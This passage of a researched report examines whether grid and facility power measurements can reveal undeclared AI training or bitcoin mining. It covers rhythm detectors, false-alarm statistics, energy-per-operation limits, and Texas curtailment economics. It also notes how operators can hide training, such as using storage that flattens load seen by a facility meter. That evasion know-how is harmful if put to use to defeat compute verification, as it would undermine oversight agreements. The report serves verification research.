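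The test used about 13 hours of recordings, all made on one day. Kimpson had placed 192 training episodes, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among periods of declared inference. The recordings cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate there could be as high as six an hour.

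Such a monitor depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time on the test day, which any inspector would notice. A less obvious mistake was to use idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but not to teach the monitor what normal work looks like. The idle recordings then looked unusual and raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarms on declared work either. Running some known training exposes this fault, since the working monitor flagged every window of it and the faulty one flagged only 0.17 percent.

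An alarm from this monitor means only that the work is undeclared. Work unrelated to AI kept it in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The monitor suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run, but it would be of little use to a grid operator who has no list of declared work. Kimpson tested it with one small model on one GPU.

Power measurements can also identify which program a rack of servers is running, at least in ordinary scientific computing. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes work from 2015 to 2017 in which a single sensor measured the current drawn by a rack of 36 servers 120 times a second. The team ran 12 standard scientific programs 50 times each. At best, they were right 97 percent of the time when they identified a program, and they found 95 percent of its runs. Results varied by program and were weaker when several ran at once.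 The servers had no GPUs, and none of the programs trained a model. The project was partly a response to a 2014 incident in which researchers were caught mining cryptocurrency on a computer belonging to the US National Science Foundation.

### Following a drifting rhythm at the site's supply

Kimpson and colleagues designed a method that looks for the training rhythm using a single meter on the supply to a whole site. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts. If one GPU overheats or a network link is congested, every step takes longer, and these slowdowns can last from tens of seconds to hours. A search for a sharp peak at one frequency fails when the peak moves during the recording.

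They borrowed a solution from passive sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, which also look for faint tones that drift. With 20 readings a second over five minutes, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the average power, which leaves only the fluctuations.
2. Cut the record into frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half. Five minutes give 36 frames.
3. Calculate the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency in each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 0.0625 Hz apart, so the range they search, 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, contains 23 of them.
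4. Divide each strength by the median strength in that frame and take the natural logarithm. A frequency of typical strength scores 0, and one that is 20 times stronger scores 3.
5. Choose one frequency in every frame, so that the choices form a path through the record. The path's score is

   V = (sum of the 36 frame scores − number of 0.0625 Hz steps between neighboring frames) ÷ 36.

6. Find the path with the highest V, and report training if V exceeds a threshold.

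Subtracting a point for each step separates training from noise. A real training rhythm stays strong at nearly the same frequency from frame to frame, so a path can follow it in few steps. Noise from inference may be strong at 0.6 Hz in one frame and at 1.3 Hz in the next, and jumping between them would subtract 11 points. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

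Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site where one large job, either training or inference, used 90 percent of the peak AI power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They set the threshold so that the method wrongly flagged 1 percent of the records in which the large job was inference. The method detected every training run when the rhythm's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, 99 percent at 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz. A search for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent with no drift, but only 59 percent at 0.1 Hz and 23 percent at 0.4 Hz. In a separate simulation, several classifiers that combined the path score with other features detected every training run even when unrelated work made up half the load.

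All of these records came from a computer model. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's figures, but the research team made the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements. Its strong noise probably made the test harder than it would be at a real site, but their standard setup made the test easier by assuming that the power supplies and transformers pass the rhythm to the meter unchanged. The 96 percent is therefore a prediction, and they plan to check it with an outside meter on real multi-GPU training.

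Grid measurements show that regular swings in data centers' power use can reach the transmission network. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a year of records from Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem and later traced it to the computers' work. The review does not specify the type of work, and 0.40 Hz is within Ko and Zhu's range for fine-tuning but below their range for training.

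Power swings from some training runs may be too slow for the current method to detect. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for these swings, so a cycle could last as long as 20 seconds. The method searches only down to 0.3 Hz, a cycle of about 3.3 seconds, and its 16-second frames are too short to hold a full 20-second cycle. An inspector could use longer frames to cover slower swings, but each five-minute record would then contain fewer frames.

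### How fast the meter must be

In the simulations, the method needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. With one every two seconds, it was no better than chance.

Averaging matters because each reading is the mean power over a short period, and a longer period blurs the rhythm. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies a swing of frequency f by

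|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|.

When power rises and falls once a second, averaging over 0.1 seconds preserves 98 percent of the swing, and averaging over 0.5 seconds preserves 64 percent. A one-second average removes the swing entirely because every reading covers exactly one full cycle. Detection with one-second averages was 32 percent instead of zero because many of the simulated runs had a slightly faster or slower rhythm.

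A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a rhythm at its true frequency. With fewer, the rhythm appears as a slower one. At one reading a second, a 0.9 Hz rhythm appears at 0.1 Hz, which is outside the range the method searches. At two readings a second, a 1.2 Hz rhythm appears at 0.8 Hz, where the method can still find it. Some meters filter out fast changes before taking each reading and would need about 3.4 readings a second.

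Grid operators already own several instruments that record electricity use, but most are unsuitable.

| Instrument | Readings | Enough for this method? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility interval meter, used for billing and planning | One average every 5 to 15 minutes | No |
| GPU's own counters | One a second in Rahman and Tajdari's study | No, though their classifier uses other signals too |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 a second | Yes |
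| Fault recorder | Many more, but only around a disturbance | No, because five minutes of continuous data are needed |

Phasor measurement units, which track voltage and current on power lines, are more than fast enough. One could supply the data if it measured the site's own connection, and grid operators are adding recorders at large customers. A unit on a line that serves several customers records only their combined load. The public has no access to this data.

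### Three false alarms a day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would produce an average of 2.9 false alarms a day at a site that never trains. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is about 94 percent. For individual GPUs, Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06 percent per 30-second window would produce about 88 false alarms a day on each GPU doing work that should not be flagged.

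A single flag is even less convincing when training is rare. If an inspector checks one window at each of 100 monitored sites, and one site is training, they should expect about one correct flag and one false one.

Kimpson and colleagues handle this by combining the evidence from many windows. For each window, they calculate p, the share of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that score at least as high. They keep a running total that starts at 1 and multiply it after each window by

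1 ÷ (2√p).

A typical window without training has a p-value of 0.5 and multiplies the running total by 0.7. A window in the top 1 percent multiplies it by 5, and one that scores above all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies it by about 35. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 1,000. Two windows of the strongest kind are enough, so an ordinary training run could trigger it in ten minutes. Five consecutive windows in the top 1 percent would also trigger it.

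The multiplier averages 1 for innocent windows, so the total does not tend to grow at an innocent site. By a theorem in probability, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. The simulations produced three alarms in 2,000 innocent days, roughly consistent with this limit. An operator who disguises training can lower the detection rate at any of these distances from the chip, but this usually takes more computing time or makes training less efficient.

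The limit of one in 1,000 assumes that false alarms are independent. At a real site they may have a lasting cause, such as a machine that cycles once a second all day. In that case the running total would rise as quickly as it does for training.

### Innocent work that looks like training

Kimpson and colleagues tested their classifiers on five simulated loads that don't train a model, and the classifiers flagged each one as training at least 97 percent of the time. One was a calculation unrelated to AI that repeated about once a second, as a climate simulation might. In another, inference requests arrived in regular pulses. A third was a power-control loop that cycled at 0.4 Hz. The other two did the arithmetic of training but discarded the results.

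If two workloads draw power on the same schedule, their records at the meter are the same, whatever the computers are calculating. A better classifier or a faster meter would not tell them apart.

Batch inference is probably the most common workload at AI sites that resembles training. When a company runs a model over a large set of documents or test questions, its GPUs may start each batch together and pause together to move data. Large services may also dedicate some servers to reading prompts, which can produce a similar cycle under constant load. Nobody has measured how regular these cycles are at a real site, but a test on one GPU suggests they could be mistaken for training. Kimpson applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to recordings of a GPU reading prompts. One version wrongly flagged every window as training, and the other flagged 2.4 percent.

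Hardware can create its own power rhythms. The power-management loop in Nvidia's A100 adds a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varies. This should matter less at a large site, because the loops on different cards don't run in step. With 10,000 GPUs, the loops' combined cycle would be about 100 times as strong as on one card, while a training rhythm would be 10,000 times as strong. Building equipment can also cause oscillations. Dominion once recorded one at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours, and the data center's owner confirmed that the UPS units had caused it. That is too fast to be mistaken for training, but a slower fault of the same kind might be.

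A meter far from the site can also pick up power oscillations from other sources. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* mentions that arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators have long caused pulsating demand. In 2019 a steam turbine in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz, which was still 50 MW when it reached New England, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. An observer therefore has to measure the power on the site's own line before attributing an oscillation to the site.

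Gravitational-wave detectors also pick up false signals, and researchers keep a list of known ones to ignore. An inspector could make such a list for each site, but would need access to its equipment. Without that list, an alarm is a reason to ask the operator what was running, but weak evidence that a model was being trained.

### Smoothing that protects the grid

Utility limits on power swings give many operators a reason to remove the training rhythm, even if they aren't trying to hide it from inspectors. Southern Company, for example, limits slow oscillations to 10 MW and those between 5 and 55 Hz to 2.5 MW, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. Operators can comply by changing the software, as Meta did when it gave its GPUs dummy work during pauses, or by installing batteries or other storage to absorb the swings.

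Compliance alone would probably leave a detectable rhythm. A 200 MW site could still oscillate by 10 MW, or 5 percent of its load, whereas the combined load of 10,000 independent inference servers would fluctuate by about 0.3 percent. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, equipment that halved the swing near the rhythm's frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing at least 90 percent of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced the detection rate to between 45 and 63 percent.

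Storage big enough to flatten the load completely would hide training from a facility meter. The site could then look as steady as a bitcoin mine, so a flat record doesn't rule out training unless the observer knows what smoothing equipment the site has. An inspector can still detect training by placing a meter between the storage and the computers, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too. A grid operator can't take these measurements because its equipment stops at the edge of the site.

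### Power does not show how much computing took place

Even if a meter correctly identifies training, its readings give little information about the size of the run. Some rules depend on that size. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Energy use seems like a natural way to check a run's size, since every operation uses energy.

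Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation varies too much for power draw to give a precise count of operations. On an Nvidia A100, they measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers and partly on their values. Even if an inspector knows the chip is using 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so 10²⁶ operations could take 31 to 61 gigawatt-hours.

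They then asked how much undeclared computing could be consistent with a power reading, as a share of what the machine could do in the same time in the declared number format. They call this share β and put an upper limit on it:

β = the smaller of [h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_extra + b] and [(1 − h) × γ].

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The terms r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy use of that work, and r_extra is the least energy an undeclared operation can use, measured at 0.51 picojoules. The term b, about 0.26, allows for uncertainty in the power the chip uses for things other than computing. The factor γ is 2 because the A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

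The first bracket is the amount of undeclared work that the uncertain part of the energy could power, and it grows with the declared work. The second is the amount that fits in the remaining machine time, and it shrinks as the declared work grows. The two are equal when the declared work uses 42 percent of the machine. At that point, an energy reading can't rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared format.

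That limit assumes the worst value of every unknown at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of real jobs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the second job did extra work equal to 41 percent of the machine's capacity. The true limit for the A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

β falls to 0.34 if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed and where it keeps its data, and can rerun the declared work on matching hardware. It reaches 0.059 only if the inspector can also assume that any undeclared work resembles the two jobs they measured and that the chip was never cold during the period. Inspectors can't currently verify the clock speed from outside, and rerunning the work hardly helps without knowing that speed.

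These measurements come from individual A100s, using each chip's own energy counter. A facility meter would add uncertainty about cooling and power losses, and the researchers have no version of the formula for a site with thousands of chips. This matters for any agreement that permits small training runs but restricts large ones, because the permitted runs also have a rhythm. An inspector who detects that rhythm would need other evidence to tell whether the run is over the limit.

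## Does switching off when power is expensive identify a mine?

Bitcoin miners earn little from each megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. Outsiders can calculate roughly how much, estimate the power price at which a mine should switch off, and check whether a site does so. Most of the evidence comes from Texas, where large customers may pay wholesale prices that change through the day. Large customers there also have reasons to cut their use when power is cheap, and some of those reasons apply to AI sites too.

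### When mining stops paying

Miners track their income with the hashprice, the average daily revenue from one petahash per second (PH/s), or 10¹⁵ guesses a second. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula as

hashprice = (new coins + fees per block) × blocks per day ÷ total computing on the network × bitcoin price.

The other half of the calculation is the machine's efficiency, e, the energy it uses per terahash (10¹² guesses), in joules. Machines that supply 1 PH/s draw e kilowatts, so in a day they use 24e kilowatt-hours, or 0.024e MWh. If the hashprice is H dollars, mining covers its electricity as long as power costs less than

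H ÷ (0.024 × e) dollars per MWh.

A hashprice of $40 and an efficiency of 20 joules per terahash (J/TH) give a break-even price of $83. The current hashprice is much lower. It fell to $19.04 on December 6, 2026, below the record low set a week before, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). The table applies the formula to the two Bitmain machines that Belov compares and to a machine in between.

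| Machine | Efficiency | Break-even at $40 | At $25.93 (November 29) | At $19.04 (December 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S21 XP | 13.5 J/TH | $123 | $80 | $59 |
| Typical machine in the example above | 20 J/TH | $83 | $54 | $40 |
| Antminer S19K Pro, an older model | 23 J/TH | $72 | $47 | $34 |

These prices cover only the machines' own electricity. At a mine with a PUE of 1.06, like Hut 8's Vega, the S21 XP's break-even price drops from $59 to about $55, and pool fees lower it a little more.

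The break-even price can also recover without any change at the site. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the bitcoin network resets the difficulty of guessing, so if many miners switch off, the rest soon earn more. Belov cites an estimate that the next reset will cut difficulty by 6.59 percent. That would raise the hashprice by about 7 percent if the bitcoin price held steady.

### What an hour of AI computing is worth

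The same calculation for a rented GPU divides its hourly rent by its power draw. The H100 server in the test mentioned earlier drew at most about 1.05 kW per GPU, so each dollar of hourly rent works out to about $950 per MWh. Rent would have to fall to about six cents an hour for a GPU to earn as little per MWh as an S21 XP does now.

That income would not pay for an AI site. To pay for themselves in five years at Epoch AI's construction costs, servers and networking need to bring in about $600 for each MWh they use. The gap explains why many miners have moved into AI, which offers higher returns than mining, as Francis (2026) reported in *Bitcoin News Today*.

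Texas power prices sometimes rise above what AI computing earns. In August 2023 they reached about $4,000 per MWh, according to Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*. An operator paying that price would need more than $4 an hour per H100 to cover the electricity. A site that shuts down only during such spikes could be a mine or an AI facility, but one that shuts down whenever power passes $60 per MWh is probably a mine.

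### Avoiding the summer peaks

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. A customer's share of the cost of transmission lines each year depends on its average use during four 15-minute intervals the year before, which are the intervals of highest statewide demand in each of June, July, August and September. Texans call this the four-coincident-peak rule, or 4CP. These intervals matter more to many large customers than any price spike.

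TheEnergyMag's *Texas' Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly $50,000 a year for each megawatt that runs through all four peaks. Majumder and colleagues calculate $29.76 million for a 500 MW mine, or nearly $60,000 per megawatt. On the lower estimate, each peak costs $12,500 per megawatt. A one-megawatt load uses 0.25 MWh during a 15-minute peak, so the charge works out to $50,000 per MWh.

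Power itself can be cheap at these times, because solar farms are still producing in the late afternoon. Statewide demand peaked at around 84 GW in 2025, when power cost about $25 per MWh, according to TheEnergyMag. A mine that switched off then was avoiding the transmission charge, since even an S19K Pro mining machine would have made money at that price.

Operators learn the official intervals only afterwards, so they have to guess. All four peaks in 2025 came on weekdays at 5:00 or 5:30 p.m., but demand came close to those peaks on many other afternoons. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) says ERCOT's forecasts treat the 11 days of highest demand in a month as candidates. Suppose an operator stops for three hours on each of those days, or 132 hours over the four summer months, while power costs $25 per MWh. A mine of S21 XPs would lose about $4,500 per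 megawatt in profit and save $50,000. An AI site that earned $600 per MWh would lose about $76,000, more than it would save.

If the AI site guessed the peak times better and stopped for only one hour on each of the same days, it would lose about $25,000 and still save $50,000, as long as its customers accepted the interruption. One hour starting at 4:45 p.m. would have covered all four peaks in 2025. Cutting use on summer afternoons is therefore weaker evidence of mining than cutting it when power is modestly priced.

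In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed replacing the four summer peaks with one in every month, each measured over 30 minutes. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires the commission to amend its transmission rules by December 31, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. With twelve peaks, a mine would have a reason to cut its power use in January as well as in August.

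Another part of the commission's plan would make switching off a weaker clue at new sites. Large new customers would agree a maximum demand with their utility, and that figure would set their minimum bill for at least 20 years, however little power they used (Masum, 2026, *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*). A mine already paying the minimum would save nothing more by switching off.

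### Reserves, contracts and emergency orders

ERCOT also pays customers to stand ready to reduce their use. In January 2026, most of these reserve services, when sold a day ahead, paid an average of $6 to $7.50 per megawatt for each hour of readiness, up from less than $4 in December (ERCOT 2026). A payment of $6.87 would add about 12 percent to the revenue of a mine running S21 XPs and about 1 percent to that of an AI site earning $600 per MWh. A mine can only reduce its use if it is running, so the payment may also keep its machines on when power costs slightly more than they earn.

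Reserve customers may switch off without a price signal. For one service, the customer installs a relay that disconnects it when the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, drops to a set level of 59.7 Hz or slightly higher. Other customers must respond within 10 or 30 minutes of an instruction, according to Butler (2026) in *ERCOT Operations*. A price chart would not explain these cuts, but a record of the grid's frequency or ERCOT's instructions might.

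Many miners buy power under long-term contracts. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) gives about $30 per MWh as a representative price for large Texas miners. Such a contract does not necessarily change the market price at which a mine switches off. If the miner can sell the power back when the market price reaches $200 per MWh, stopping earns $170 per MWh, while mining with an S21 XP earns $29 per MWh. The two are equal at a market price of $59 per MWh, the same break-even as before. A miner whose contract doesn't allow resale can keep mining through a price spike.

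Company reports of power credits are a partial check on whether a mine switches off when power is expensive. Majumder and colleagues cite the annual report of Riot, which operates the 700 MW mine at Rockdale, as evidence that miners earn credits both for selling reserves and for reducing their use. Reserve credits pay a company for being available to cut its use, so it can earn them in a month when its machines never stopped. Monthly or annual totals also don't show which hours the site was off.

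Finally, ERCOT may order large customers to cut their grid demand. Under Senate Bill 6, it has been building software to send these orders when it expects a shortage. The first version covers certain customers that share a site with a power plant, and a later one is meant for customers whose backup generators can supply at least half their load. Few mines have generators, so the later version would mainly affect data centers. A data center that obeyed might keep computing on its own power while its grid demand fell sharply.

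### What Texas mines have done

Majumder obtained hourly records from the grid operator ERCOT of the power used by what it calls large flexible loads, most of which are crypto mines. The records contain about 29,600 hourly readings from three regions of Texas, covering different periods between January 2021 and December 2022. After adjusting for weather, the calendar and the growth of the mines, he found that load between noon and 7 p.m. from June to September was about 9 percent lower than in other hours in 2021 and about 39 percent lower in 2022.

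Those averages include mild days when nobody expected a peak, and they combine mines that respond strongly with mines that don't. Cuts can be much deeper on the hottest days. Batten (2026) reports in *The Grid's Best Friend Just Left the Building* that Riot and others reduced their power use by more than 95 percent during the peaks of August 2023. Batten is a bitcoin advocate, and his figure describes some of the most responsive companies on extreme days, so it is closer to an upper limit than to typical behavior. According to Majumder and colleagues, ERCOT has reported that mines respond differently to the same conditions.

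Majumder found that mining load also responded to power prices, but only above a threshold that rose with the hashprice. Below that threshold, the mines ran near full capacity. At $75 per MWh and a hashprice of $150, a 1 percent rise in the power price reduced mining load by about 0.3 percent. With a hashprice at the bottom quarter of the range in his main sample, the reduction was about 0.5 percent. At the top quarter, it was close to zero.

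The hashprice was then about eight times what it is now. An older 30 J/TH machine would have broken even at about $208 per MWh, compared with $59 for an S21 XP today. If miners still behave the same way, they should now switch off at much lower power prices and more often. Majumder's records end in 2022, which is too early to test this.

Majumder and colleagues studied hourly load records from 2022 for mines of at least 75 MW in one region. The mines' combined load averaged 371 MW. Between 3 and 7 p.m. in summer, the correlation between mining load and the day-ahead price was −0.42 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). In the other months it was −0.29. The mines cut back as strongly in June, August and September as in July, although day-ahead prices were not especially high in those three months. The peak charge was probably the reason.

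Mines differ even more clearly from most other customers in how their load responds to heat. During summer daytime hours, statewide demand rose with temperature (correlation 0.89), while mining load fell (correlation −0.40). At night, mining load rose slightly with temperature, probably because of cooling.

The same study found no link between the mines' daily electricity use and recent changes in the bitcoin price. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Majumder's later finding about the hashprice, because the tests were different. The earlier test compared a whole day's electricity use with a stock trader's measure of price momentum, while the later one examined whether mining revenue changes the response to expensive power, as the break-even formula predicts.

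Butler's account of ERCOT's forecasting matches the seasonal pattern. In the four summer months, mining load can drop sharply from early afternoon, though much less on days when nobody expects high demand. In other months it usually varies little during the day but may fall sharply in the evening, as solar output fades and prices rise.

### Data centers that also cut back

Some data centers and crypto miners voluntarily reduced their power use during a winter storm in January 2026, according to ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, quoted in Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). He did not say how many megawatts they cut or whether the data centers ran AI. They can't have been trying to avoid the 4CP charge, which depends only on summer demand.

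The data centers' cuts may have been small. ERCOT lowered its demand forecast by 13 percent after the storm began, but its *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes the lower demand mainly to warmer weather than expected in some areas and to closed schools and businesses. ERCOT never asked the public to conserve power. The episode is good evidence that data centers sometimes cut back, but it provides little evidence of how much.

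AI operators can cut their load by postponing batch work, sending requests to another region, or lowering the power limit on each GPU. They can also save a checkpoint and pause a training run, as they do after a hardware failure. Pausing doesn't bring the load near zero because idle GPUs keep drawing power, and a checkpoint lowers demand only to 20 to 25 percent of its full level. To match a mine's 95 percent cut, an AI operator would have to turn the servers off or switch them to generators.

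ERCOT still expects most of the flexibility to come from miners. In a report on outage risk in Far West Texas, ERCOT (2026) says crypto mines have historically used less power when prices are high. It warns that the risk remains even if some mines cut back, because demand from inflexible customers keeps growing.

### Telling the patterns apart

| | Bitcoin mine | AI site that pauses work | Data center that moves to generators |
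|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the cut | Up to 95% or more, or partial if the machines differ in efficiency | Often partial, and 75–80% in a full pause with servers left on | Up to the whole load |
| Power price that triggers it | About $35–60 per MWh in December 2026 | Hundreds of dollars or more | Depends on fuel cost, or on an order |
| Trigger follows the hashprice | Yes | No | No |
| Likely frequency | Whenever power passes the trigger, plus hot summer afternoons | Rare, unless its work can wait | Mostly peaks and emergencies |

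The table omits how quickly a site cuts its power use because speed doesn't distinguish these uses well. Mines can cut back in minutes (Cai, Sadali and colleagues, 2025, *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining*), but a training run can stop in seconds. A site's equipment may also disconnect from the grid within a fraction of a second because of a nearby fault, which has nothing to do with price.

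The trigger price is the most specific clue, because an observer can use it to calculate the machines' efficiency. Suppose half of a site's load drops out when power passes $35 per MWh, on a day when the hashprice is $19.04, and the rest drops out at $59. The first group has an efficiency of 19.04 ÷ (0.024 × 35), or about 23 J/TH, which matches the S19K Pro. The second matches the S21 XP. An AI site might also cut its load in two steps, but both steps would match mining machines only by coincidence.

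Tracking the power price that triggers shutdowns over several weeks would be even more convincing. Between November 29 and December 6, the S21 XP's break-even price fell from $80 to $59. At a steady power price of $70, a mine using these machines would have run on the first date and shut down on the second. AI and cloud operators have no reason to change their behavior when the hashprice falls.

A grid operator could run this test because it has the power prices and a meter at the site. The public has the prices and the hashprice but almost never the site's load. ERCOT gave Majumder only regional totals, under a confidentiality agreement. An inspector with a facility meter could run the test as well as the grid operator, and a second meter behind the generators would also show whether the computers had stopped or switched to generator power.

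### When a mine keeps running, or never starts

A facility that keeps running when power is expensive may still be a mine. Its contract may not let it resell electricity, or it may have a private supply, as Crusoe's early containers at oil wells did, so that the grid price doesn't affect it. In a market where power rarely costs more than $59, a mine with the newest machines could run nonstop for weeks and look as steady as a large training run. A high hashprice has the same effect.

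At the other extreme, a mine may be off nearly all the time. Belov calculates that an S19K Pro loses about a dollar a day at a flat five cents per kilowatt-hour ($50 per MWh). A site full of them would sit idle until the hashprice recovered, and its load profile would show neither mining nor price response.

If enough customers switch off to avoid a peak, that interval may no longer be the peak, as Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* points out. An observer who checks only the four official peak intervals from a past summer could therefore miss the afternoons when a mine cut its power use most. The better test is what the site did on days when the forecast suggested a peak.

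If a site switched off on hot afternoons for several summers and then began running through them, its owner may have replaced the mining machines with accelerators. The owner may instead have kept mining under a new contract or new transmission rules, so the observer needs to check those before concluding that the hardware has changed.

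## What do grid disturbances reveal about a site?

A short circuit on a high-voltage line lowers the voltage for miles around until circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Many large computing sites stop drawing grid power when this happens, even though nobody asked them to and the price of power has not changed. How much load disappears and how it returns depend on the equipment between the substation and the chips.

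The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) has documented sites that failed to ride through voltage dips and sites whose own power use caused oscillations on the grid. The ride-through failures are larger and better known, but the oscillations are better evidence of what the computers are doing.

### Why a brief dip makes load disappear

Engineers give voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.7 "per unit" means 70 percent of normal. Power supplies in servers and mining machines are built to draw constant power, so they need more current when the voltage falls, 43 percent more at 0.7 per unit. A supply that can't draw enough current has to run on its capacitors, which store very little energy.

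A mining machine's capacitors last about 14 milliseconds, according to Crofford (2025), in *Improving LVRT Capabilities*. His slides give a total capacitance of 0.00188 farads and a voltage that can fall from 420 to 360 volts before the supply stops. The energy available is

½ × 0.00188 × (420² − 360²) ≈ 44 joules,

which a machine drawing 3.1 kW uses up in 14 milliseconds. Breakers often need three or four cycles of the 60 Hz supply, or 50 to 67 milliseconds, to clear a fault. Surviving a complete loss of voltage for 160 milliseconds would take 47 capacitors instead of four, which Crofford, whose company repairs mining machines, considers impractical. The machine's control board loses power too, so the machine has to start up again. Crofford says it returns to full power more than five minutes after the voltage does.

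When grid voltage dips, a data center's UPS can switch the load to batteries. Schneider Electric's slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) describe two versions of its UPS software. The older version always switches to batteries when voltage falls below 0.5 per unit. Between 0.5 and 0.85, the response depends on the UPS model and its load. After switching, the unit waits for one second of stable voltage, then moves the load back to the grid over about 10 seconds. With the newer version, the unit draws on the grid and batteries together during moderate dips and can return to 90 percent of its grid power within 0.3 seconds. Two otherwise identical buildings can therefore respond differently if only one has the update.

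### Three large losses in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt repeated the short circuit. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers, which moved to backup power.

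Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 MW, came with the third voltage dip. Data center owners told NERC that some sites count dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds, which was enough to trigger this switch. The 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours, although the dips ended in less than two minutes.

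Some data centers use a diesel rotary UPS, which can also keep them off the grid for hours. It has a spinning flywheel instead of batteries and starts a diesel engine as soon as the voltage dips. Staff typically have to switch the load back to the grid manually.

A second large loss followed on February 17, 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and 12 other states, puts each loss at about 1,500 MW. Utility Dive reported that NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put the losses at about 1,400 MW in July 2024 and 1,800 MW in February 2025.

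The largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230 kV line. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. The reduced power flow raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. That is about 290 MW less than the two waves combined, perhaps because some load returned before the second wave. A site's upper voltage limit therefore matters as well as its lower one, since a site that stays connected through a dip may still disconnect if the voltage rises when its neighbors leave.

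Dominion reported at the NERC conference in February 2026 that the load took more than three hours to return after the first two events since July 2024. After later events, most of it returned in about 1 to 15 minutes. Responses differed between customers, and sometimes between buildings of the same customer. Some data centers rode through without switching, and their distance from the fault did not explain why.

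### Losses at Texas mines

In Texas, ERCOT found a similar problem at bitcoin mines. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, lists 24 events from November 2023 to January 2025. He labels them all as crypto, though the table gives no type for one 10 MW site. He says the recently connected large sites in an earlier set of events were crypto "to our knowledge".

ERCOT found these events by looking for a fault, a jump in the grid's frequency, and a drop of more than 100 MW in the combined demand of large customers. The list therefore omits smaller drops and sites that kept drawing power through a fault. In four of the events, the fault disconnected the line that supplied the mines, so their equipment could not have stayed connected.

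Gravois identifies each site only by a letter, but gives its voltage and its power use before and after. The table below compares sites that experienced nearly the same voltage.

| Date in 2024 | Site | Phases affected by the fault | Lowest voltage (per unit) | Load before (MW) | Load lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 31 | Load A | One | 0.407 | 212 | 45% |
| May 31 | Load B | One | 0.403 | 338 | 21% |
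| August 27 | Load A | Three | 0.405 | 92 | 74% |
| August 27 | Load B | Three | 0.405 | 367 | 64% |
| October 29 | Load G | One | 0.628 | 68 | 100% |
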